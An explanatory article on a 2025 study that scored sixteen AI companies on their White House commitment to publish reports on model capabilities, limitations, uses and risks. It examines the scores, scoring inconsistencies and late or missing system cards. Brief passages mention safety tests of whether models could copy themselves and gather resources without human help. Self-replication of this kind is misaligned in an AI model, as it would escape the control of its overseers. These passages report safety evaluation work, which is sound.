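# Stanford's 2025 scoring of public reporting on AI models by the White House signatories

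## What the companies promised to publish

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen technology companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on the development of artificial intelligence. In commitment six, they promised to report publicly on what their AI models can do, where the models fall short, which uses suit them and which do not, and what risks they pose to society. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on all eight commitments, using their public documents as of the end of 2024. The average score on commitment six was 64%. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, scored 100% and Apple 14%.

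Jennifer Wang of Brown University and Kayla Huang of Harvard University were the lead authors, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford were their co-authors. They posted the full paper as a preprint in August 2025. Wang and colleagues published a shorter version that October in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).

### Eight commitments, three rounds of signing

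The White House grouped the commitments under safety, security and trust. Under safety, companies promised to red-team their models (try to make them behave harmfully to find weaknesses) and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. Under security, they promised to protect model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments, under trust, were to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, prioritise research on societal risks, and develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

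Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight that followed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple was the last to sign, which the White House announced on 26 July 2024 in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

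The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and created no mechanism to monitor whether companies kept them. On the first day, the Associated Press story in Federal Times, *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023), pointed out that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The administration presented the commitments as a "bridge to government action", and the companies said they intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The Trump administration later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody rescinded the commitments. When they disappeared from Anthropic's transparency page in early 2025, the company's co-founder Jack Clark said this was a mistake and not a change in substance, and that Anthropic continued to follow them,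 according to People of Color in Tech (2025).

### The text of commitment six

The wording of the commitment comes from the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the short document that accompanied the July signing. The heading of commitment six lists capabilities, limitations, domains of appropriate and inappropriate use, and a discussion of societal risks "such as effects on fairness and bias". The paragraph below it starts from the premise that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use. It then sets out separate duties to publish reports and to include certain information in them.

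The companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". This covers only public releases, so a model that a company uses only internally needs no report. The release must also be "significant", a term that the White House left undefined. Because the commitment covers "all" such releases, a company with three in a year must publish a report on each, and an excellent report on one does not make up for missing reports on the others. The wording sets no deadline, but since the stated purpose is that users should understand what they are using, the natural reading is that the report comes out with the model or soon after.

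As to contents, the reports "should include":

- the safety evaluations that the company conducted, including in areas such as dangerous capabilities;
- significant limitations in performance that bear on where the model is suitable for use;
- a discussion of the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of the adversarial testing that the company conducted to judge whether the model was fit to deploy.

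The last item calls for results, so a statement that testing took place is not enough. Amazon lost a point in the study over this distinction. Both items on testing cover only tests that a company ran. If commitment six is read literally, a company that ran no safety evaluations has none to report, and its failure to run them falls under commitment one, the promise to red-team.

Companies need to publish their evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". These capabilities include helping someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The case for this limit is obvious, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker. But the White House named nobody to decide what is responsible, so each company decides for itself. When a company publishes no results, outsiders cannot tell whether it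 considered them too sensitive or never ran the test.

Wang and colleagues turned the heading and the list of contents into seven yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators. These cover capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses, inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing. All seven concern what a company reported, and none covers whether it published a report for every significant release.

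The September signatories accepted the same commitment six, word for word, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), but the text around it is somewhat softer. The introduction adds that AI companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing a system, and the list of risks for red-teaming now applies only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A company like Palantir, which Wang and colleagues do not regard as a frontier model developer, could plausibly cite the addition to the introduction to defend a less detailed report.

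### Which models are in scope

The larger change in September was to the scope clause. In both versions, the commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models (models that produce text, images or other content) above a set level of power. The July text sets that level at the "current industry frontier" and gives as examples OpenAI's GPT-4 and image generator DALL-E 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan. Only models more powerful than these were in scope, so those commitments did not cover the products the July signatories were already selling. The September text replaces the industry frontier with the "current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

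Suppose IBM releases a language model that beats every earlier IBM model but trails GPT-4. The September text, which IBM signed, would commit it to publishing a report on that model if the release is significant, while the July text would not, however many customers rely on the model. Under the July text, commitment six would have required almost nothing of companies that do not compete at the frontier, which may be why the White House changed the scope.

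The July text compares a new model with released models, while the September text compares it with the best model the company has "produced". If a company keeps its strongest model in-house and releases a weaker one that is still better than anything on the market, that release falls within the July scope but, on a literal reading, outside the September one. A smaller, cheaper version of a company's leading model will usually fall outside both, even if it becomes the version most people use.

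It is also unclear what "current" means. If it refers to the day of signing, the July signatories owe a report on every significant release more powerful than the models of mid-2023, which now includes a great many models. If it refers to the day each model is released, only a model that was the most powerful in the world when it came out would count, and some of the seven might never owe a report. The examples in the July text fit either reading. The White House also did not specify, in its September fact sheet or its announcement about Apple, whether the first seven companies had moved to the new scope or which scope Apple had accepted.

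Wang and colleagues scored one flagship model or system per company, the one they judged most prominent or capable at the end of 2024. They chose flagships because the July text names several companies' flagships and the September text refers to each company's most advanced model. They acknowledge that other models may also be in scope.

### The documents in which companies report

Commitment six leaves the form of a report open, and companies have mostly used kinds of document that they already had.

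The oldest of these is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a record of one to two pages to accompany a trained model. The template has nine sections, among them intended use, evaluation data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Researchers had recently found that commercial face recognition made more errors on darker-skinned women, and Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted developers to report performance separately by age, race or sex, and by combinations of these. They also wanted a list of out-of-scope uses, inspired by the warning labels on food and toys. Much of commitment six resembles this template, including the pairing of appropriate with inappropriate uses and the attention to fairness. The paper's two worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments, so it is unsurprising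 that the template has no section on dangerous capabilities.

System cards are longer and cover a model as the company deploys it, with the safeguards around it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* dates from March 2023, four months before the first signing, but already contains most of what commitment six calls for. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe the model, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. The card covers twelve areas of risk, including privacy, cybersecurity, weapons proliferation and false statements by the model, and compares an early version of GPT-4 with the version OpenAI launched after adding safeguards. It also includes a preliminary test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, which concluded that GPT-4 probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI cautioned that the card was not comprehensive, and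 left out custom fine-tuning and image capabilities.

A technical report resembles a research paper. It typically outlines how the developer built the model and gives the model's results on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. Some developers add a section on safety.

Cloud providers also publish documentation for businesses that build on their services. AWS (2022), Amazon's cloud division, introduced its AI Service Cards on 30 November 2022, before the commitments, to set out intended uses, limitations, design choices and advice on deployment. In December 2024 AWS (2024) added cards for Nova, the model family that Wang and colleagues scored. In the card for a later model, *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, AWS tells customers that it will revise the document in response to their feedback and recommends that they test the service on their own content.

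Usage policies are terms that customers must accept, and they mainly list prohibited uses. They often apply to a company's whole range of products, so they contain little information about any particular model. Still, Wang and colleagues found OpenAI's, Scale AI's and Stability AI's disclosures of inappropriate uses in these policies.

In practice, the "report" on a model is often several documents. Amazon's technical report on Nova covers capabilities, tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and work on societal risks. Its service card covers limitations, intended uses and unsuitable uses, such as legal or medical advice. A document's name is not a reliable sign of what it contains. Anthropic says it publishes "a model or system card or addendum" with each new model family. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) says that most system cards cover only the underlying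 model, not the rest of the system, and that sections, metrics and risk categories differ so much between companies that comparison is extremely difficult. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) surveyed 100 model cards and found technical categories of information in over 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

Much of this predates July 2023, so a company could meet a good part of commitment six by carrying on as before, which makes the promise harder to judge. The law firm Slaughter and May observed at the time that several signatories already released some information about their models and withheld the rest, citing competition and safety. It doubted whether the commitments would make them release more.

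### Why public documents can test this promise

Wang and colleagues relied only on what the companies had published, which is a serious limitation for most of the eight commitments. A company that guards its model weights well but, for good security reasons, publishes nothing about how it does so would score zero. They concede this and identify commitment six as the exception, because in it the companies promised to publish. A company that has not published its model's limitations has not reported them, and a thorough enough search can establish whether it has published them.

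The exception is slightly less clear-cut than the study suggests. Under commitment one, the companies also promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in the same "transparency reports" that commitment six describes. A complete report would therefore explain how a company tests its models as well as what the tests found. None of the study's 30 indicators specifically requires that explanation.

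## How the study scored the documents and what it found

Wang and colleagues modelled their yes-or-no indicators on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an earlier index by Bommasani, Klyman and others that scores AI developers on 100 questions. They took the wording directly from the White House text. They wrote 30 indicators for the eight commitments, between two and seven for each. Commitment six has the most, so it accounts for almost a quarter of a company's overall score. The promise to reward outsiders who report flaws has two and accounts for a fifteenth.

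A company gets one point or none on each indicator. Wang and colleagues chose this method because narrow questions leave less room for judgement, but they concede that it discards information. For example, a company that publishes one useful line about its model's limitations earns the same point as one that publishes ten pages.

### The search and the scoring

The cut-off date for company documents was 31 December 2024. The authors excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses because they thought it fairer for companies to control their own scores by deciding what to publish.

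The researchers first collected each company's main documents on its generative AI products by hand: blog posts, press releases, research papers, model cards, developer documentation, product policies and safety frameworks. They then used a script to query Perplexity, an AI search engine, about every pairing of company and indicator, 480 in all. Each query used a standard question about what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and requested links. The researchers reviewed the linked documents themselves and used Perplexity only to add to their manual search. They had also considered search tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but found that Perplexity's was best at finding relevant documents they did not yet have. In total they reviewed hundreds of documents. They do not claim to have found everything, since companies take down old pages and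 place important ones several layers deep in their websites.

Two of the four authors then scored all 480 pairs independently, each backing every score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on about three-quarters of the pairs, and all four authors discussed the rest until they agreed on a score. The authors worked out the detailed test for each indicator partly during this stage, as their disagreements revealed ambiguous wording. They published every final score with a short justification.

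A score of zero means that the authors found either no relevant documents or only documents that fell short of the test, so a company that scored zero may still have taken action.

Under commitment two, on sharing information, Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing that went beyond what was already public. Meta claimed to have kept that commitment by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers disagreed, but gave Meta points for the same material under commitment six.

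### The seven tests

These are the seven indicators for commitment six, with the test that a company had to pass and the number of companies, out of 16, that passed it:

- Capabilities: the company publishes documentation of what its flagship model or system can do (16 passed).
- Inappropriate uses: it publishes the unintended and prohibited uses (15).
- Limitations: it documents limitations of its own model or system, as opposed to those of AI in general (12).
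- Appropriate uses: it publishes the intended uses (12).
- Societal risks: it describes the model's effects on risks to society, such as fairness and bias (7).
- Safety evaluations: it publishes evaluations that target severe risks, such as CBRN threats and child safety, and go beyond toxic language and bias (5).
- Adversarial testing: it publishes the results of the adversarial testing it conducted to judge whether the model was fit to deploy (5).

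Most of these tests stay close to the White House's wording, but the test for safety evaluations is stricter. The White House asked for whatever safety evaluations a company had conducted, while Wang and colleagues gave a point only if the evaluations covered severe risks. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia published safety results in their technical reports but scored zero because none concerned CBRN threats. Cohere, which published tests for toxicity and bias, also scored zero. The test as written also omits the White House's exception for results that would be irresponsible to disclose, so a company that relied on that exception to withhold all its results on severe risks would score zero.

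The other indicators are fairly easy to pass. Several companies passed on capabilities with benchmark results, but Inflection passed with examples of prompts and responses. Scale AI passed by stating that Donovan, its system for military and intelligence customers, can help plan operations and analyse targets. On limitations, Google passed with a short section at the end of its Gemini technical report, and Cohere passed by specifying which languages its model supports. A full score means only that a company covered every topic, however briefly.

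### What each company scored

The study scored sixteen companies on seven indicators for commitment six, public reporting. They earned 72 of 112 possible points, or 64%. This was the second-highest average of the eight commitments, after the 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, where companies whose models produce neither got full marks by default. The average across all 30 indicators was 53%, and the average for protecting model weights was only 17%. These figures and the scores below come from Wang and colleagues' preprint, as revised on 24 September 2025.

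The table splits each company's score into the four indicators that describe a product and its uses (capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses and inappropriate uses) and the three that concern risks and tests. This split is derived from Wang and colleagues' scores, but they do not make it in their paper.

| Company | Flagship model or system | Product and uses (of 4) | Risks and tests (of 3) | Total (of 7) |
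|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 4 | 3 | 7 (100%) |
| Amazon | Nova | 4 | 2 | 6 (86%) |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 | 4 | 2 | 6 (86%) |
| IBM | Granite 3.0 | 4 | 2 | 6 (86%) |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 4 | 2 | 6 (86%) |
| Cohere | Command R+ | 4 | 1 | 5 (71%) |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 | 4 | 1 | 5 (71%) |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 4 | 1 | 5 (71%) |
| OpenAI | o1 | 2 | 3 | 5 (71%) |
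| Salesforce | XGen | 4 | 0 | 4 (57%) |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 (57%) |
| Adobe | Firefly Image 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 (43%) |
| Inflection | Inflection 3.0 / Pi 3.0 | 3 | 0 | 3 (43%) |
| Palantir | AIP | 3 | 0 | 3 (43%) |
| Scale AI | Donovan | 3 | 0 | 3 (43%) |
| Apple | Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models | 1 | 0 | 1 (14%) |

When a company does not generally build its own models, the authors scored a system instead, as with Palantir's AIP and Scale AI's Donovan.

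### Describing products and reporting tests

In the two middle columns, the companies earned a total of 55 of the 64 points (86%) for describing a product and its uses, but only 17 of the 48 points (35%) for reporting risks and tests. Ten companies got full marks in the first group. Only Anthropic and OpenAI did so in the second, and seven companies got no points there.

The strict test for safety evaluations explains only a small part of this. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia all published safety evaluations of some kind but scored zero. If all five had received the point, the share for risks and tests would have risen to 46%, still far below 86%.

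Commercial incentives are a more likely explanation. Wang and colleagues say that market forces clearly encourage companies to report capabilities, the one indicator that every company passed. Market forces probably encourage companies to report uses too, because customers want to know what a product is for, and a list of prohibited uses helps the company when a customer misuses it. Results showing how a model misbehaved under attack do little for sales, and critics may well quote them.

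Eleven companies scored zero on adversarial testing. Four of them, Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, described their red-teaming but did not publish the results. Google mentioned three types of external testing in its technical report on Gemini but gave no findings from them. Meta described only its methods in the model card for Llama 3.3. These zeros are hard to excuse, because commitment six specifically calls for results, and a company that has red-teamed its model has some. The exception for irresponsible disclosure does not obviously apply, since the White House attached it to safety evaluations and not to adversarial testing. A company could still reasonably leave out the details of an attack that works, but that does not justify withholding all its results.

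Wang and colleagues found no relevant evidence for Inflection, Salesforce or Stability AI on any of the three indicators for risks and tests. Yet according to the rulings on commitment one, all three companies had said that they red-teamed their models. Inflection had mentioned hiring outside experts, Salesforce had reported 19 internal exercises and two external ones, and Stability AI had described red-teaming in the model card for Stable Diffusion. It seems likely that all three companies had results and did not publish them.

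Adobe, Apple, Palantir and Scale AI also scored zero on all three. Palantir had published ethical principles, but nothing specific about the risks of its platform. Scale AI evaluates the safety of other developers' models and has published a testing framework that covers societal risks, but the authors found no safety evaluation of its own product, Donovan.

### Members of the Frontier Model Forum and the rest

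Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had the six highest scores on the full set of 30 indicators. At the end of 2024, these six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of advanced AI. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Members and non-members were less clearly divided on commitment six. IBM and Nvidia, both non-members, scored 6 of 7, level with Amazon and Google and ahead of Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which tied with Cohere, another non-member. IBM and Nvidia had each published a technical report that covered capabilities, societal risks and red-teaming results, and a model card that covered limitations and intended uses. IBM's cloud service terms and Nvidia's model licence covered prohibited uses. Each company lost its only point on safety evaluations, and both were among the five companies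 that published adversarial testing results. This suggests that a company can report well without being at the frontier or having an especially large safety programme. IBM scored zero on all three indicators for red-teaming itself, because the authors did not find enough information about what its red-teaming covered or how its outside testers worked.

Apart from IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, non-members reported almost nothing on risks and tests. Forum members earned 12 of 18 possible points on those indicators. The ten non-members earned 5 of 30, all from those three companies. The difference was small for describing products and uses, where members scored 92% and non-members 83%.

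The companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher on commitment six than those that signed in September, earning 76% of the points compared with 61%. Wang and colleagues found a larger gap in the same direction across all 30 indicators. They doubt the extra two months explain it, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish before the cut-off, and suggest that the first group's business practices fit the commitments better. If they are right, a high score is weak evidence that signing changed what a company published.

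### Anthropic, OpenAI and Apple

Anthropic earned all seven points with two documents. Its flagship was the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but three of the points came from the model card for the earlier Claude 3 family, where Anthropic listed areas for improvement, intended uses and unintended uses. The other four came from an addendum on Claude 3.5, where Anthropic published benchmark results, evaluations of catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and the model replicating itself, and tests for discrimination, stereotypes and CBRN threats. The addendum also included results from red-teaming the model with multimodal prompts, which can combine images and text. A customer who wanted the complete report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to read both documents and assume that the uses and weaknesses listed for Claude 3 still applied.

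OpenAI came first overall, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), but two of the five points it lost were for commitment six. Its flagship was o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. In the o1 system card, OpenAI published safety evaluations and the results of external red-teaming. It also assessed CBRN risks and the model's impact on different industries and occupations, which earned it the point for societal risks. OpenAI therefore earned all the points for this commitment that most companies missed, but not two that most of them earned. The authors judged that the system card covered a number of safety challenges but did not comprehensively describe the model's limitations. They also found that OpenAI's usage policies listed what customers may not do but did not describe what the model is suited to. Some other companies passed with so little that a page or two of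 ordinary product documentation would probably have earned OpenAI both points.

OpenAI scored one point higher than Anthropic overall, despite scoring two points lower on commitment six. It made up the difference with points for its consumer privacy documentation, a partnership to speed up cancer patients' access to treatment, and a free AI course for schoolteachers. These may all be worthwhile, but they don't help someone who wants to know what o1 can and cannot do. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to how well a company reports on its models.

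Apple earned its single point by reporting its models' language and reasoning capabilities in a technical report. The report also came close to meeting three other indicators. Apple discussed a limitation, but it concerned the use of language models in general to grade answers. It gave the rate at which its models responded to adversarial prompts, along with human ratings of harmful output. Wang and colleagues do not explain why this did not count as a safety evaluation, but presumably it was because the results did not target severe risks. Apple also described manual and automatic red-teaming but did not publish the results. Wang and colleagues found nothing relevant on intended uses, prohibited uses or societal risks.

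Apple signed only in July 2024, five months before the cut-off. The short time partly excuses its missing test results, but it is a weaker excuse for the missing list of prohibited uses, which is quick to write and which all 15 other companies had published.

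## How well the scores stand up

Many of the scores are judgement calls. Before any discussion, the two scorers gave the same answer on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which is generous because two people answering yes-or-no questions will often agree by chance.

### Agreement between the scorers

The usual correction for luck is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two scorers agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. To calculate it exactly, one needs to know how often each scorer awarded a point, and the authors did not publish this. They did publish the final scores, in which companies earned about 53% of the points. Suppose each scorer also awarded points 53% of the time. By chance alone, both would award the point in 0.53 × 0.53 = 28% of cases and both would withhold it in 0.47 × 0.47 = 22%, so they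 would agree about half the time. Then:

kappa = (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.5

This estimate does not depend much on the assumption. If one scorer had awarded points 60% of the time and the other 45%, kappa would still be about 0.52. On the scale researchers most often use, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate" agreement, and "substantial" agreement starts at 0.61.

Of the 480 decisions, 48 were also close to automatic. Eight companies had no models that produce audio or images, so they automatically got all four points for marking such content. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. If the scorers agreed on all 48, they agreed on 73% of the other 432.

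The kappa of 0.5 was measured before the authors finished the tests and settled the 117 disagreements, so the final scores are probably more consistent than it suggests. Nobody has measured how much more consistent they are, which would require new scorers to use the finished tests.

The authors did not publish a separate agreement rate for commitment six. At the overall rate, the scorers would have disagreed on about 27 of its 112 decisions, or an average of 1.7 of the seven for each company. One decision moves a company's score by 14 percentage points, so Amazon's lead over Meta (86% to 71%) is too small to mean much. The gap between Anthropic and Apple is far too large to be the result of scoring errors.

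### Inconsistent rulings

The clearest inconsistency is OpenAI's score on limitations. The authors withheld the point because the o1 system card was not comprehensive, but the written criterion does not require that, and Google and Cohere passed with far less. The o1 card does document weaknesses specific to the model, including how often it gave false answers in tests of factual knowledge, so OpenAI should have passed under the criterion as written.

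OpenAI's other lost point, for appropriate uses, is also doubtful. For Scale AI and Palantir, the authors accepted general descriptions of what the product is used for. OpenAI had published something similar in September 2024, when it announced an early version of o1 and suggested uses for healthcare researchers, physicists and software developers. It probably lost the point because the authors looked in its usage policies instead.

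Stanford counted CBRN results towards OpenAI's point on societal risks but gave Meta no point, because its model card for Llama 3.3 covered CBRN risks, cybersecurity and child safety but not fairness or bias. CBRN results should count for both companies or neither. The White House text supports excluding them, since its list of risks for red-teaming puts "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination" in a separate item from biological and cyber risks. Meta's zero therefore seems right. OpenAI's point also seems right, because the o1 card includes fairness tests, among them a standard set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes.

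Yes-or-no scoring makes these rulings matter more. Wang and colleagues defend it by arguing that narrow questions leave less to judgement. This is convincing for a question such as whether a company published a list of prohibited uses, but less so for limitations, where the scorer has to decide how much is enough and the written test sets no amount. Their better defence is that others can use the published justifications to produce their own scores. Readers also needed those justifications to spot the inconsistencies.

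### What counts as a safety evaluation

The criterion for safety evaluations is clearer, but Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia each lost a point because it requires evaluations of severe risks. That requirement is defensible, because if any safety test had been enough, a company could have passed with one benchmark for toxic language, and the indicator would have overlapped heavily with the one on societal risks. But if IBM, for example, never tested its model for CBRN risks, it had no such results to report and did not break this promise by omitting them.

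It is also unclear whether the authors applied the strict test evenly. They denied IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia the point for lack of CBRN results, but they justified Google's point by citing only evaluations "around potential misuse", without naming any severe risk.

If all five companies had received the point, the average for commitment six would have been 69% instead of 64%. IBM and Nvidia would have scored 100%, as Anthropic did.

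### One model per company

The authors scored flagship models because of the wording of the commitments and because many companies build most of their AI products on these models.

Gemini 1.0 was an odd choice as Google's most prominent or capable model at the end of 2024. Google had announced it in December 2023 and had since released Gemini 1.5 and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0. Stanford judged Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on models from December 2024. Google's six points therefore reflect its reporting on a year-old model, not on the models it was promoting at the cut-off.

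Scoring Llama 3.3 may have hurt Meta. It is a mid-sized model that came with a model card. In July 2024, Meta had released a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, with a long research paper that included a section on safety testing and red-teaming. If Stanford had scored that model instead, Meta might well have earned the point for adversarial testing.

Microsoft was scored on Phi-4, which was probably outside the scope of its commitments. Phi-4 is a small model, with 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft's best-known AI products, such as Copilot, have relied mainly on OpenAI's models, so the argument that a flagship is central to a company's products does not fit here. The July 2023 text that Microsoft signed covers only models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4. Phi-4 does very well at mathematics for its size, but Microsoft disclosed that the model's range of skills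 is limited. If Phi-4 was out of scope, Microsoft earned its five points for reporting it had not promised to do, and the two points it missed are not evidence of a broken promise.

Salesforce's flagship model was probably out of scope too. The company's points for capabilities and limitations come from a technical report on XGen-7B, which it released in mid-2023, before it signed in September. The text it signed covers only models more powerful than the best one it already had. Its two points for uses come from model cards for Einstein, a different line of Salesforce products. No single Salesforce model had all four kinds of documentation credited in the score.

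### The documents behind the points

The authors give Google a point for listing intended uses in Gemini's model card, but they cite the model card for Gemma, a separate family of smaller models that anyone can download. The policy they cite for the point on prohibited uses also appears to be Gemma's. Google would probably keep both points if the authors cited the right documents, because the Gemini technical report contains a model card and Google has a general policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI. For Inflection's prohibited uses, the authors describe its terms of service but cite its privacy policy.

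Some citations also appear to conflict with the cut-off of 31 December 2024. The authors give 2025 dates for the sources on Google's intended uses, IBM's prohibited uses and Inflection's capabilities, and record accessing them on 24 May 2025. All three are web pages that a company can revise at any time. The authors may well have seen the same content before the cut-off, but a reader cannot confirm this from the citations.

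Some scores may also be too low, since a missed document can only lower a company's score. The paper does not describe any step in which companies could check their scores and point to pages the search had missed. This would have been especially useful for Apple, for which the search found nothing relevant on three of the seven indicators.

The table shows how much the disputed decisions affect the results. The alternative scores were calculated from the published ones and do not appear in the study.

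| Change to the scoring | Points (of 112) | Average | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 64% | |
| Any published safety evaluation earns the point | 77 | 69% | IBM and Nvidia rise to 100%, Cohere and Microsoft to 86%, Apple to 29% |
| OpenAI gets the points for limitations and appropriate uses | 74 | 66% | OpenAI rises to 100% |
| Google and Salesforce lose the points for uses that rest on documents for other products | 68 | 61% | Google falls to 57%, Salesforce to 29% |
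| All of these changes | 75 | 67% | |

The average score is fairly robust, staying between 61% and 71% whichever of these changes one accepts. The ranking is much less robust. With all the changes, Anthropic, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI would share first place. Companies would still score higher for describing products and their uses than for reporting risks and tests, earning 83% and 46% of the points respectively, compared with 86% and 35% in the published scores.

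### Differences between versions

The average across all eight commitments varies slightly between versions of the study. It was 52% in the first version of the preprint and is still 52% in Wang and colleagues' abstract for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The revised preprint has 53%. The AIES paper has 54% in its abstract but 53.3% in its results section.

Some companies' overall scores also changed. Microsoft's fell from 83% to 73%, Anthropic's from 83% to 80% and Google's from 80% to 77%. These were probably corrections to the text rather than new scoring decisions, because the first version already gave the six members of the Frontier Model Forum an average of 74.4%, which matches the lower scores. With the higher scores, the average would have been 77%.

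A similar mistake remains in the AIES paper. The company scores Wang and colleagues list there average 52.5%, not 53.3%. Most of the difference comes from Palantir. In the preprint's appendix, they gave Palantir all three points by default for protecting model weights, since they do not consider it a frontier developer. In the AIES paper, they list it among the companies that scored zero on that commitment. The same inconsistency explains why the average for protecting model weights is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results.

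There is no sign that these errors affected commitment six. The AIES paper has no table of scores by commitment, but the details it gives match the preprint: every company passed on capabilities, only Apple failed on inappropriate uses, and OpenAI lost the same two points. The errors are small and mostly concern totals that matter little for public reporting. Still, anyone who quotes an overall score should name the version it comes from.

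### What the design leaves out

The scores do not measure whether the companies' reports are accurate. A company that played down a serious weakness could earn the same point as one that described it candidly, and Wang and colleagues excluded the outside analyses that might expose the difference. They also gave credit for steps towards a commitment even when a company's other conduct worked against it. For example, Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children under commitment seven, although the authors note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

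The scores also don't reflect when a report was published. A report released with the model earned the same points as one released six months later, as long as both appeared by the cut-off. That delay matters a good deal to a customer who started using the model on the first day.

The scores also do not cover a company's other releases. Anthropic's 100% is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, so it is not evidence that Anthropic, or any other company, published a report for every model that needed one.

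Finally, the study cannot establish whether the promise caused any of the reporting. Some of the evidence predates it. Scale AI, for example, earned its point for inappropriate uses with a policy from 2022, the year before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to show what they changed as a result. For the 2023 commitments, someone could still measure how much the scores rose by applying the same seven questions to what the companies had published before they signed.

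## Releases without reports, and what other evidence shows

In commitment six, companies promised a report on every significant release, but Wang and colleagues scored only one model per company, so a company could score 100% and still break the commitment. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI and Google released several prominent models weeks or months before reporting on them, and OpenAI released one without a system card.

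### Late and missing reports

| Model | Public release | Report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | System card, 8 August 2024 (87 days later) | The card would also cover features not yet released |
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | System card, 25 February 2025 (23 days later) | OpenAI had tested it before launch |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Model card, 16 April 2025 (22 days later) | The release was experimental |
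| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | It was not a frontier model |

The longest delay, in reporting on GPT-4o, falls within the period the study covers, but it did not affect OpenAI's score because the study scored o1 as the company's flagship. OpenAI launched GPT-4o with text and image input and held back its new voice features. That gave it a reason to delay a complete report, but no obvious reason to delay reporting on the parts people were already using. In July 2024, before OpenAI had published its own account of the testing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* relayed a whistleblower's account, from a Washington Post story, that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a week.

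Deep research is an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI built it on a version of o3, a model it had not yet released, and first offered it to subscribers paying $200 a month. OpenAI published the system card on the day it extended the product to cheaper plans. Anyone could buy the $200 plan, and commitment six covers public releases at any price, so the first launch counted, though OpenAI may have seen the later one as the real release. OpenAI said it had finished its safety tests before the first launch, which makes the delay harder to excuse because it already had results to publish.

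Google told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an experimental release and that a model card would follow when the model became generally available. Commitment six has no exception for experimental releases. Google had put the model in its consumer app and opened it to free users within days. Gemini 2.5 Pro also topped a popular public ranking of chatbots when it came out, so the July 2023 text covered it on any reading. The experimental label also doesn't explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had been generally available since February 2025, still had no report in early April.

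OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1 is better. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was not at the frontier and would not get its own system card. This is a good answer if the "current industry frontier" in the July text moves with each release, because OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models. If the phrase refers to the models of July 2023, GPT-4.1 was well above the threshold and OpenAI had committed to publishing a report. OpenAI published some safety results in a new online hub a month later, when it added the model to ChatGPT, which fulfilled part of commitment six, but late.

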